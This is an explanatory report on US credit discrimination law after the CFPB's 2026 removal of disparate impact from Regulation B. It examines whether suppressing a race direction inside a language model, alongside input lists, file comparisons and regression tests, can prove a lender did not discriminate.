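# Suppressing a language model's internal features as evidence in credit compliance reviews

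## What a lender has to prove, and what feature suppression is

In the United States, a lender may not let an applicant's race, sex or certain other characteristics decide whether that person gets credit, or on what terms. This duty comes mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 and Regulation B, which fills in the Act's details. Bank examiners, state attorneys general and courts can require a lender to show that it complied. Over the past half century, lenders have come to do this by showing what information went into a decision, comparing how similar applicants fared, and documenting how their scoring models work.

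Those methods were developed for loan officers and for statistical models with a known list of inputs. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions and summarize or score documents, has no such list when it processes what an applicant wrote. Feature suppression is a technique from research on how these models work internally. An engineer looks for the pattern in the model's internal numbers that tracks a concept, such as the applicant's race, and removes that pattern while the model runs. If the score then stays the same, or if the lender keeps the pattern suppressed permanently, the lender has a new kind of evidence to show a reviewer. The value of that evidence depends on what the lender has to prove, which a federal regulator changed in 2026.

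### The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its terms

The 1974 Act banned discrimination based only on sex and marital status. Congress rewrote it in 1976 and extended the ban to race, color, religion, national origin and age, though age is protected only for applicants who can legally sign a contract. The ban applies to every part of a credit transaction. The Act also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have in good faith used their rights under the federal consumer credit statutes. Each of these characteristics is a "prohibited basis" under Regulation B. The Act covers business as well as consumer credit, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide for consumer attorneys, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. A separate statute, the Fair Housing Act, covers mortgages and other home-related loans, and its prohibited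 bases include family status and disability.

Lawyers distinguish two ways of breaking such a law. One is disparate treatment, which means treating an applicant differently because of a prohibited basis. A loan officer who asks only Black applicants for extra documents is doing this openly. A lender that turns down everyone from certain ZIP codes because mostly Black families live there is doing it through a proxy, a permitted piece of information that stands in for the prohibited basis.

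Disparate impact does not require such a motive. It occurs when a neutral rule hurts a protected group more than others and lacks an adequate justification. A minimum income requirement, for example, applies to every applicant but may exclude a larger share of one group than of another. Under the official commentary to Regulation B in effect until July 2026, such a rule could be unlawful unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a way that affected groups less unequally.

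Suppression is relevant to a charge of disparate treatment, where the dispute is over what caused the decision, but alone it would not answer a charge of disparate impact. A model can contain no information about an applicant's race and still give one group lower scores, because incomes and credit histories differ between groups. Suppressing a race feature would leave that difference in scores in place.

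### What the 2026 rule changed

ECOA does not use the term "disparate impact". The Federal Reserve Board, which issued the first Regulation B, took the idea from committee reports on the 1976 amendments. The Senate committee had cited *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the 1971 employment case on which disparate-impact law is based. From 1977, the regulation included a note that Congress had intended an "effects test", an older name for disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over the regulation in 2011 and kept the note.

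On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), that deleted it. The rule took effect on July 21. It followed an executive order of April 2025 that set a federal policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. The rule replaced the old note with a statement that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and barred for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex as a condition of special credit programs for underserved groups.

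The Bureau's argument depends on statutory wording. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because part of that statute, the phrase "otherwise make unavailable", refers to the consequences of an action as well as to the mindset behind it. ECOA has only "on the basis of", which the Bureau reads as not referring to effects. Opponents answered that the Court used those same words in *Griggs* when it described disparate impact, and that section 805(a), one of the two Fair Housing Act sections in the 2015 case, has no wording about effects either. The Bureau replied that section 805 also contains an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless unless disparate-impact liability existed, and that ECOA has no such exemption.

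The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact. According to the CFPB, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, both with little analysis, and the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts assumed that it does without deciding the question.

According to the Bureau's new comment on disparate treatment, the Act still forbids neutral criteria, but only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them with the intention of helping or harming people on that ground. The lender with the ZIP code list would still be liable. A lender whose model picked up a stand-in for race during training, without anyone's knowledge, is a much harder case, and the comment does not address it directly. The lender's position would weaken if it later discovered the stand-in and kept using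 the model, since the comment covers criteria "applied" with intent as well as those designed with it. However, knowing about an effect is not legally the same as intending it.

Many commenters warned the CFPB that intent is especially difficult to prove with AI-driven credit models. The agency answered that neutral policies may still violate the Act if they are proxies or pretexts, and that the loss of disparate impact was Congress's choice. Industry groups asked it to declare that statistical gaps alone cannot establish disparate treatment, but it left that question to the courts. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) described the rule as limiting claims to cases with evidence of intentional bias, such as emails. That description is narrower than the regulatory text, which does not list acceptable evidence.

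An older provision on credit scoring is still in force and may matter more for language models than anything the Bureau added. Under it, a statistically sound scoring system may include age, as long as it does not count age against an elderly applicant, but "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." The Bureau also wrote that directly considering a prohibited basis in evaluating an application would typically amount to disparate treatment. So for a credit card or a personal loan, the central federal question has become whether the lender used a prohibited basis. The drafters had scorecards in mind, where a reviewer can read the list of variables. It is unsettled whether a pattern that a language model computes for itself counts as a "variable" or as "consideration".

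### The suits against the rule, and the states

The rule may not last, because two lawsuits challenge it. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued first, in Washington, D.C., earlier in 2026. It asked the court to vacate the rule but not to suspend it in the meantime, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League, a civil rights organization, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in the federal district court in Massachusetts over all three changes, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* also covers this case. NCLC and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, so NCLC's published reading of the rule is also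 that of counsel for one side. No report of a ruling in either case had appeared by early December 2026, and the rule remains in force.

Even if the rule survives both suits, it does not bind courts on the meaning of the Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that applicants can sue lenders under ECOA themselves and may still argue that it covers disparate impact. Mortgage lenders face such claims in any case, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act stands. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal would not undo that decision.

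For other kinds of credit, state law is now the strongest basis for a disparate-impact claim. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders by letter that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful in the state. Greenberg Traurig reports that courts and enforcement agencies in New York and Illinois have interpreted their states' statutes that way, and NCLC also counts California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strong laws. *September White Paper* (2026), from AFSA, a trade association of consumer lenders, reports that Illinois and New Jersey preserved or strengthened disparate impact while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. In guidance that covers lending, fourteen state attorneys general said on September 17, 2026 that civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them (Smith,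 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

New Jersey has gone furthest in codifying the disparate impact doctrine. Its civil rights division adopted a full regulation on December 15, 2025, covering home lending among other fields. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on September 3, 2026, and Romero (2026) summarized the complaint in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. The association says the rule lets challengers use national or census figures in place of data on the lender's own applicants, and requires home lenders to prove that no less discriminatory method would have served their purpose. It also reports that state officials have said the rule covers credit history and minimum income requirements, and that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lending.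 These descriptions come from one party, and no judge had ruled when the suit was first reported. If they are accurate, a lender in New Jersey could prove beyond doubt that its model never used race and still have most of its defense left to prove.

### Who asks for the proof

Bank examiners are the most regular audience. They work for federal agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), visit lenders on a schedule and can demand files, data and model documents even if no applicant has complained. Their questions have shifted with federal policy. *The CFPB's Proposed Disparate Impact Amendments to Regulation B* (Cubita and Guerrero, 2026) recounts how the OCC and the federal regulators of insured banks and credit unions told the institutions they supervise how they were adjusting after the 2025 executive order. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the Federal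 Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact enforcement, but advises businesses to keep evaluating gaps in outcomes because states and private plaintiffs may take a different view.

State attorneys general investigate suspected violations, and one has already required an AI lender to produce proof on a continuing basis. The Massachusetts attorney general settled with a student loan company over disparate impact in its AI underwriting. According to Paul Hastings, a law firm that advises lenders, the settlement requires the company to run fair lending tests on all of its AI underwriting models and set up an internal team to oversee them. FBT Gibbons, another law firm, cited the settlement as a reason for lenders to avoid abrupt changes in their fair lending policies.

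The lender's own validators, who are staff or consultants who did not build the model, ask similar questions before any outsider does. They check that the model works as intended and that its limits are known, as bank supervisors expect in their guidance on model validation. Courts examine the evidence last and least often, but they test it hardest, because an opposing party has every reason to attack it and can hire experts to do so. Evidence prepared for a validator, who can look at everything, may work poorly for a judge who has to choose between two experts.

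### How a language model represents an applicant

A language model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for each token. It then recalculates each token's list in a series of layers, several dozen in a large model, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. Suppose an applicant writes, "The church in Jackson burned down in 2023, and I lost my job there." Before the first layer, the list for "there" holds little beyond the word itself. Some layers later, it can also reflect that "there" was a church in Jackson that burned down.

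The list of numbers at a given layer and position is called a representation. The model computes its output from the top layer's representation at the end of the text. The output is normally a prediction of the next token, but a developer can add a small component that turns the representation into a single number, such as a risk score.

Researchers have found that concepts correspond more often to directions than to single numbers in the list, which usually don't stand for anything a person could name. A direction is a set of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a measure of how strongly the concept is present. An internal feature for race is a direction along which texts that signal a Black applicant tend to give different totals from texts that signal a white one. Credit modelers often use "feature" to mean an item of data fed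 to a model, such as income, which is more clearly called an "input variable."

To find a race direction, an engineer can write pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of race, such as the applicant's name. The engineer then runs them through the model and subtracts one group's average representation from the other's. Alternatively, the engineer can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts race from the representation, and use its learned weights as the direction. Some researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each representation as a few active units, each meant to stand for one concept. All these methods depend on the texts the engineer chooses. If those texts signal race only through names, the direction may miss other signals, such as a hometown or college, and if the names also suggest age or social class, the direction may pick that up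 too.

Suppression takes only a short piece of code. At a chosen layer, the code computes each representation's component along the race direction and subtracts it before the next layer begins. If one applicant's component is 3.1 and another's is −2.4, both become 0. The engineer can instead hold the feature constant by setting both to the average over all applicants. The rest of the representation, which is at right angles to the race direction, stays the same. The model's trained weights also stay the same, so the engineer can run the same application with and without suppression and compare the results. In a related technique called steering, the engineer adds or subtracts a chosen amount of an internal feature to see how the output changes. Mathematical guarantees about how removal affects later layers hold only under stated conditions.

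### A lender that suppresses the race direction

Most lenders that use language models use them for tasks around the credit decision, such as pulling figures from bank statements and tax forms, summarizing files for a human underwriter, drafting internal credit memos and answering customers. The scores that decide most consumer loans still come from statistical models that work on tables of numbers, such as income, debts and payment history. Having a language model score an applicant's own words is less common, and public evidence about it comes more from research than from lenders. But the tasks around the decision can raise the same legal question. If a model summarizes two equally strong files and describes one applicant as "struggling" and the other as "recovering", a prohibited basis may have affected the decision through the summaries the underwriter read.

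The direct case is easier to reason about. A hypothetical lender makes unsecured personal loans. Besides the usual figures, its application form has free-text boxes where applicants explain why they want the money or how they missed a payment. A language model processes this text and returns a risk score from 0 to 100, which the lender uses in its decision. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained numbers and run it on their own computers. Suppression requires access to the model's representations, and a customer who rents a closed model over the internet normally gets only the output. The form has no box for race, but applicants sign their names and mention the historically Black college they attended or the language they speak at home, and the model can pick up such signals. The lender's engineers have found a race direction, and they remove it at one middle layer of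 the model.

The lender could use suppression as a test, scoring a few thousand past applications with and without it and reporting how far the scores moved. Little movement would be evidence that this direction, at this layer, had little influence on those scores. A large movement would leave the lender with a record that could count against it. The lender could also use suppression as a control, leaving it on for every live application and arguing that the model cannot act on race at all. This stronger claim needs more evidence, because the applicant's words still enter the model before the removal, and later layers may be able to reconstruct race from the information that remains.

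## Proof from the inputs: showing that the factor was never given to the model

The oldest proof that a credit model does not discriminate is a list of its inputs. The lender lists every item of data the model receives, such as income, debts and months since the last missed payment, and shows a reviewer that race, sex and the other prohibited bases are not among them. The proof suits a scorecard, which awards points for each item and adds them up. If the list is complete, two applicants with the same listed data must get the same score, whatever their race.

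### Regulation B's test for a scoring system

Under Regulation B, a credit scoring system evaluates applicants "mechanically", from key attributes of the applicant and aspects of the transaction. It has a special legal status if it is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". The CFPB sets four conditions for this in section 1002.2(p):

- The data come from a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants who applied within a reasonable preceding period.
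- The purpose of the system is to evaluate creditworthiness in the lender's legitimate business interests, such as keeping bad debts low.
- The developer used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it.
- The lender revalidates it periodically and adjusts it when its predictions weaken.

Every other way of evaluating applicants is a "judgmental system". A lender may buy a scoring system from someone else, but it has to validate the system on its own applicants once it has enough of them. A system that fails this validation loses its status for that lender.

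The status matters mainly because, according to the CFPB's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, only systems that meet the four conditions may use age as a predictive factor. A lender with such a system can award points for age, as long as applicants aged 62 or older get at least as many as the most favored younger group. In a judgmental system, the lender can use age only to interpret other information. For example, a short job history means less in an applicant who has just left school.

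The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* also covers lenders that use separate scorecards for different ages. Using one card for applicants in their twenties and another for everyone older does not count as scoring age. Putting elderly applicants in a narrow age band of their own does count, and the lender must then ensure that the system does not penalize them as a class. No other prohibited basis has such an exception. The commentary assumes that a scoring system generally avoids disparate treatment because it treats all applicants objectively. It identifies the risk as human discretion used alongside the score.

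A language model may not qualify for the special status. A general-purpose model asked for a risk score was trained on ordinary text, not on a comparison of good and bad borrowers, so it probably fails the first condition. A lender that trained the model further on its own loan records would have a better case. Without the special status, the system is judgmental, and the lender is not allowed to consider age directly. But an applicant who writes "since I retired" still gives the model a rough indication of her age.

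### What examiners checked under Bulletin 1997-24

For almost three decades, OCC examiners had their own guidance on scorecards, *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), known as Bulletin 1997-24. In an appendix on fair lending, the agency wrote that national banks could avoid open discrimination by knowing the prohibited bases and keeping them out of the predictive variables.

The OCC also looked at how banks chose a scorecard for each applicant. It was illegal to sort applicants by any prohibited basis other than age, even if the scorecards were statistically sound. It was also illegal to sort them by something linked so closely to a prohibited basis that it could serve as a proxy. The OCC's example was a separate scorecard for people whose main language was Spanish. Because such applicants are likely to be Hispanic, the bank could expect close scrutiny and might face legal challenges.

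Where the score alone decided the outcome, applicants with different scores were not "similarly situated", and different results for them were not disparate treatment. But an employee could still introduce disparate treatment before scoring, by describing an applicant's credit information subjectively or by helping only some applicants to improve their applications. An employee could also do so afterwards by overriding the score. Examiners concentrated on overrides and compared applicants from different groups who had scored about the same.

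The bulletin also had a rule for neutral variables that hurt one group more than others. The OCC would accept such a variable without further scrutiny if it had a statistical relationship to loan performance and "an understandable relationship to an individual applicant's creditworthiness." Banks were to avoid variables that had little influence on the total score but significantly disadvantaged a protected group. The agency also said it would closely scrutinize any bank that replaced a variable its vendor had found to be predictive.

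A list of a model's variables was not always enough to settle an examination. In September 2001, an OCC lawyer said examiners were finding more and more "fundamentally flawed" scoring models in fair lending exams, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OCC Finds Growing Trend in Flawed Credit Score Models* (2001).

On April 17, 2026, the OCC (2026) rescinded the bulletin and its appendix when it issued new guidance on model risk with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance does not cover generative AI. The law firm Orrick notes in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that it also lacks the detailed discussion of override analysis found in the documents it replaced. Regulation B still bars prohibited bases from the variables, but banks no longer have the OCC's explanation of when it would treat a neutral variable as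 justified.

### Screening the remaining variables for proxies

A ZIP code can still act as a proxy for race after race is removed from the inputs, so lenders also screen the variables they keep. They seldom know an applicant's race, so they have to estimate it. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and where they live to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. The lender in the study estimated sex from first names.

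With these estimates, an analyst can measure how closely each variable tracks group membership and how much it improves the model's predictions. A variable that tracks group membership closely and adds little to the predictions should be removed, but one that predicts defaults for an obvious reason, such as debt relative to income, can usually stay even if groups differ on it.

For machine-learning models, this sorting is harder to do by eye. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, a 2021 review whose contributors include staff of the lender Discover, describes how developers use explanation techniques to estimate how much each variable adds to the model's accuracy and to the gap between groups. They remove variables that add little to accuracy and a lot to the gap. A computer can then search many alternative models for one that predicts about as well with a smaller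 gap. The candidate models never receive group data, which only the testers use.

Nobody has settled how closely a variable must be linked to a protected characteristic to count as a proxy. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) reviews several attempts. Two scholars drafted a model bill that would stop credit scores from relying on data "highly correlated" with characteristics such as race. In 2019, the federal housing department proposed that a lender could defend its model by showing that no important factor was a substitute or close proxy for a protected class, but left this defense out of its final rule. A strict correlation test would remove much of what predicts repayment, because income and credit history differ between groups.

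Because the CFPB now treats a proxy as unlawful only when the lender intends to discriminate, records of careful screening can also help a lender defend itself. Some commenters asked the agency to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined, saying the guidance needed would be too detailed for a regulation.

### A worked example with two postcodes

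A model can deny one group far more often than another without being given group membership or treating applicants from the same postcode differently. Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from each of two postcodes. Group A makes up 80% of applicants in the first and 20% in the second, and everyone else belongs to group B. The model denies 40% of applicants in the first postcode and 10% in the second, at the same rate for both groups within each postcode. Overall, it denies 34% of group A and 16% of group B.

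| | Group A applicants | Group A denials | Group B applicants | Group B denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First postcode | 400 | 160 | 100 | 40 |
| Second postcode | 100 | 10 | 400 | 40 |
| Total | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

Group A's denial rate is more than twice group B's. The gap of 18 percentage points is the product of two differences. The share of people living in the postcode with more denials differs by 60 points between the groups (80% minus 20%), and the model's denial rate differs by 30 points between the postcodes (40% minus 10%). The gap would disappear if either difference were zero.

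Deleting the postcode may not help much. Suppose the model also receives the bank branch where each person applied, and 90% of applicants in both groups use the branch in their own postcode. Group A then makes up 74% of applicants at the first branch and 26% at the second. If the model denies 40% at the first branch and 10% at the second, it denies about 32% of group A and 18% of group B. Most of the gap remains, although the variable list looks cleaner without the postcode.

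The example does not show that the lender discriminated. People in the first postcode may have lower incomes or less stable jobs, and the model may have measured this correctly. Or the model may have given the postcode extra weight because group A lives there. The list of variables is the same in both cases, so a reviewer who has only the list cannot tell which one occurred.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) found the same pattern in 20,000 real, anonymized applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. None of the baseline models received sensitive attributes. Alcarva measured the gap with the disparate-impact ratio, normally the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and the postcode example has a ratio of 0.79.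 The simplest model, a logistic regression, had a ratio of 0.67 for a marginalized subgroup that Alcarva defined by both ethnicity and economic position.

A neural network predicted defaults better than the logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.792 against 0.734, but had a lower ratio, 0.58. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Alcarva then gave some training examples more weight to balance the groups, which raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 0.011.

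These results are good evidence that leaving out sensitive attributes does not by itself produce similar outcomes, but weaker evidence that the models reconstructed anyone's ethnicity. Alcarva defined the subgroup partly by economic position, which affects the ability to repay, so some gap would be likely even in a model with no information about ethnicity.

### The input-fallacy debate

Gillis argues that regulators who rely on input lists are using a method from an earlier kind of lending. The "input fallacy" is the belief that a model cannot discriminate on a characteristic it never received. To test it, Gillis took mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, removed one protected characteristic at a time and tried to predict it from the remaining variables. The predictions had an AUC of 0.84 for whether an applicant was above the area's median age and 0.9 for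 marital status. The variables used were mostly traditional ones for mortgages, and Gillis expects newer kinds of data to reveal more about protected characteristics.

The test measures what someone could recover from the data, not whether a credit model recovers the factor and lets it affect the score. But a lender that cites a variable list without the factor is asking the reviewer to assume that the model does not do this, and Gillis shows that the assumption is unsafe.

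*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, a 2020 article by the law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, explains why a model would end up with such stand-ins when nobody intended it. Developers train models to predict as accurately as possible, so if the law withholds a characteristic that helps prediction, training will favor other data that carry the same information. Gillis draws on the article's distinction between two situations. In the first, race may predict default only because it stands in for something missing from the data, such as family wealth. If the lender collects data on wealth, race adds less to the prediction. In the second, a characteristic may be related to default directly, as with age and income from public assistance, which plausibly affect future earnings. More data will then only help the model recover the forbidden characteristic,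 and a "blind" model may end up no different from one that received it.

Excluding the factor can also widen the gap between groups. In one of Gillis's examples, colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so lacking a degree is weaker evidence of low ability for them than for white applicants. A model with race as an input can adjust for this. Without that input, the model must treat a missing degree the same way for everyone, so it overstates the risk of minority borrowers.

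The effect can go the other way. Coots and colleagues audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform, using every variable in the platform's model, which did not include race or sex. If the platform had priced risk accurately, loans to different groups should have earned similar returns. But loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. The model likely underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and men and overestimated that of women. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers checked this explanation with a model they trained on the same variables. Adding race and sex would correct the errors but break the law. In this case, excluding them favored Black borrowers and cost women money, which nobody could have learned from the variable list.

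In *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a statistical remedy that uses the protected characteristic to build the model but not to tell applicants apart. In the postcode example, suppose people in the first postcode average 30 more risk points than people in the second. An analyst who includes group membership in the model finds that the postcode itself adds 24 points and belonging to group A adds 10. A model without group membership gives the postcode all 30 points, of which 6 (60% of 10) reflect group membership. The remedy keeps the 24-point weight from the model that includes group membership, and scores every applicant as if each had the average group value. The gap between the groups' average scores falls from 18 points to 14.4, all of which comes from the postcode's own relationship to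 risk.

Pope and Sydnor's method resembles suppressing an internal feature by holding it at its average for all applicants. But their analyst measures what the group contributes and fits the other weights with that contribution taken into account, whereas an engineer who suppresses a feature in a finished model leaves the other weights unchanged.

The remedy faces a legal obstacle in the United States. The 2021 review of machine learning in lending warns that regulators are unlikely to accept methods that use protected status in training, even to make a model fairer. Lenders also generally may not collect data on protected status, except for mortgages. A lender could answer that the finished model gives the same score to applicants who differ only in race.

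There is still a good case for input rules. A loan officer who has met an applicant cannot easily prove that race played no part in the decision, but a company using a model can guarantee that race was not a variable. Gillis accepts that this makes the ban practical to enforce as long as someone documents the inputs. The alternative is to judge a model by its results. *Algorithmic Accountability*, which proposes testing each input with a statistical test drawn from employment discrimination law, warns that policies focused on outputs may allow illegitimate discrimination or require corrections that courts would probably reject. The CFPB's 2026 rule strengthens the case for input rules because it gives lenders more reason to document what they considered than to equalize results.

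Gillis's objection is strongest against lenders that overstate what the input list proves. A complete list proves that the lender did not give the model a prohibited basis as a separate input. For a scorecard with a dozen familiar variables, a reviewer can judge the proxies one by one, and the list may settle a charge of disparate treatment. The list proves less as a model uses more variables and combines them more freely.

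### Why free text defeats a variable list

This problem is most severe with an applicant's own words. Suppose an applicant to the hypothetical lender writes, "I fell behind when I left work to have my second baby, but my sorority sisters from Spelman helped me catch up." Spelman is a historically Black women's college. The sentence reveals the applicant's sex and probable race, but it also explains why she missed payments and how she recovered. All of this appears on the lender's variable list as one entry, such as "applicant statement".

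Deleting words only partly helps. Names are the obvious place to start, since compliance analysts use them to estimate race and sex. The lender could also delete "Spelman", but "sorority" and "baby" would still indicate the applicant's sex. If it deletes "baby" too, it loses the reason for the missed payments. Phrasing is harder to remove, because it may suggest where someone grew up even when no single word does. An application written in Spanish conveys the same information as the separate scorecard in the OCC's example, even if nobody has sorted the applicants.

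The usual screening methods don't fit text well either. An analyst can compare a column of incomes or postcodes with estimated race and drop the column if the link is too strong, but text has no such columns. The analyst could count how often each group uses each word. However, a language model's representation of a word also depends on the words before it, so "sisters" may reveal little in one application and a great deal in another.

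A lender could try to restore the list of inputs by having the language model fill in a few fixed fields, such as the cause of a missed payment and whether the applicant has since caught up. A conventional scorecard would then receive only those fields, and an examiner could read them. But the model would have read the applicant's whole statement first, and the model's wording could favor one applicant over another, just as it could in a summary written for an underwriter. The OCC warned in 1997 about this subjective description of credit information before scoring, and a list of the fields would not reveal it.

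## Proof from the outcomes: comparing files, matched pairs and statistical tests

A reviewer who cannot tell from the inputs whether race affected a decision can look at the decisions themselves. Bank examiners did this long before lenders had language models, because they could not observe a loan officer's reasoning either. They compare how a lender treated similar applicants from different groups and ask the lender to explain any difference. The approach also works for a model that processes free text, although similar applicants are harder to find when each has written something different.

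### How examiners compare loan files

Federal examiners use the *Interagency Fair Lending Examination Procedures*, which the OCC and four other agencies issued in August 2009. *Comparative File Review vs Matched-Pair Testing* (2026), a guide from RATA Associates, which sells fair lending software, says this edition is still in force.

Under the procedures, examiners can establish disparate treatment with overt or comparative evidence. Overt evidence is a statement or policy showing that the lender explicitly considered a prohibited basis. One example is a credit card policy that sets a limit of $750 for applicants aged 21 to 30 and $1,500 for older applicants. Comparative evidence is a difference in treatment that legitimate factors do not fully explain. Examiners who rely on it do not have to prove prejudice, or any conscious intention to discriminate beyond the difference in treatment itself.

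The OCC's *Comptroller's Handbook, Fair Lending* (2023) explains how examiners gather comparative evidence in a national bank. They choose one product, one decision and one pair of groups, such as denials of Black applicants and approvals of white applicants for personal loans over the past twelve months. If the bank denied more than 150 Black applicants, they sample 75 to 150 of those denials and compare them with up to 300 approvals. They set aside applicants who were clearly qualified or unqualified and keep the marginal ones, because lenders have the most discretion in close cases.

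The examiners then rank the denied applicants by how close they came to qualifying. Suppose the bank turned down three Black applicants because their debts were too high, at 41%, 44% and 47% of income. The applicant at 41% is the "benchmark". If the bank approved white applicants at 39%, 42% and 43%, the approvals at 42% and 43% are "overlaps", because those applicants had higher debt ratios than the benchmark.

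The recorded figures may reflect unequal help. In an example from the handbook, a bank lowers a white applicant's ratio to 42% by counting short-term overtime pay. It denies a minority applicant at 46%, although counting overtime the same way would have lowered the ratio to 41%. The examiner uses 41% for the comparison.

Examiners must treat any clear instance as a potential violation, even if the comparison involves only two files. They look for repeated or regular conduct to find a pattern or practice, which is more serious and can lead to a referral to the Justice Department.

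### The lender's explanation

A bank with overlapping files has to give a credible reason that does not involve a prohibited basis. The OCC tells examiners not to supply one for the bank. A weakness they notice in a denied applicant's credit record counts only if the bank based the denial on it at the time. Examiners also check whether the bank applied the same reason to other applicants. They should be skeptical of a loan officer who cites a "gut feeling", unless the officer can connect it to a specific fact about creditworthiness.

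Some banks answer that their staff did not know the applicant's race. The examiner then asks the bank to show that the people deciding "could not have learned" it, given how the bank processed the application. If the file contains an easily recognizable Hispanic surname, the examiner assumes that staff recognized it.

A lender that suppresses a race direction makes a similar argument about its model. If the OCC's standard for staff were applied to the model, the lender would have to show that the model could not have used the applicant's race, even though the name and the reference to Spelman were in the text. Showing that it tried to remove the information would not be enough.

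The handbook's guidance on such explanations does not apply when the evidence comes from statistical analysis. A bank cannot account for a gap across thousands of loans by explaining a few individual files.

### Regression with credit controls

When a lender has too many applications for examiners to read, they usually turn to statistical modeling. The common method is regression, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is related to an outcome while holding the others constant. For loan denials, an analyst might fit this equation:

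log-odds of denial = a + b₁ × credit score + b₂ × debt ratio + b₃ × loan amount + g × group

Log-odds express a probability in a form that suits yes-or-no outcomes. "Group" is 1 for, say, Black applicants and 0 for white applicants. If g is clearly above zero, the lender denied Black applicants more often than white applicants with the same credit score, debt ratio and loan amount. If g is close to zero and the estimate is precise, those three factors account for the gap in denials.

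The choice of controls can decide the result. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) used confidential data on mortgage applications and found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials, leaving a gap of one to two percentage points. They then used the recommendations of race-blind automated underwriting systems to show that risk information available to lenders but missing from the researchers' data explained at least part of the remaining gap. An examiner who controlled only for the observable risk factors might have attributed all of it to discrimination.

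Controlling for too many factors can hide discrimination. If a lender discriminates by postcode, an analyst who controls for postcode will find no gap. The OCC therefore wants any factor that examiners add after reading the files to come legitimately from the bank's own policies and to occur systematically.

An equation that controls for a language model's score cannot detect discrimination in the score itself, though the score is an especially tempting control. If the hypothetical lender's analyst includes the 0-to-100 risk score and finds no gap between groups, this shows only that the lender treated applicants with the same score alike. The model could still have given Black applicants worse scores because of their race. To detect that, the analyst has to leave the score out, or make it the outcome and control for the facts that should determine it. Some of those facts, such as why someone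 missed a payment, exist only in the text, so a person or another model has to turn them into numbers first.

### Estimating race from surname and address

When an analyst has to estimate race for a regression, the usual method is again Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines two sources of census data. For each racial group, the calculation is:

probability given surname and address ∝ (group's share among people with the surname × group's share in the neighborhood) ÷ group's share of the whole population

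The symbol ∝ means that the analyst rescales the results to add up to 100%. For example, in a simplified population that is 15% Black and 85% white, an applicant has a surname whose bearers are 40% Black and lives in a neighborhood that is 70% Black. The result for Black is 0.40 × 0.70 ÷ 0.15, or 1.87. For white it is 0.60 × 0.30 ÷ 0.85, or 0.21. After rescaling, the probability that the applicant is Black is about 90%. The formula assumes that within each racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

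Errors in these estimates usually make a gap look smaller. If 20% of the people in each estimated group belong to the other, and the errors are random, a true gap of 10 percentage points will appear as 6. In practice the errors are not random, because the method is more likely to misclassify Black people who live in mostly white neighborhoods, and their incomes may differ from those of other Black applicants. A small measured gap is therefore weaker evidence that the true gap is small than it would be if applicants had reported their own race.

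### What has changed since 2025

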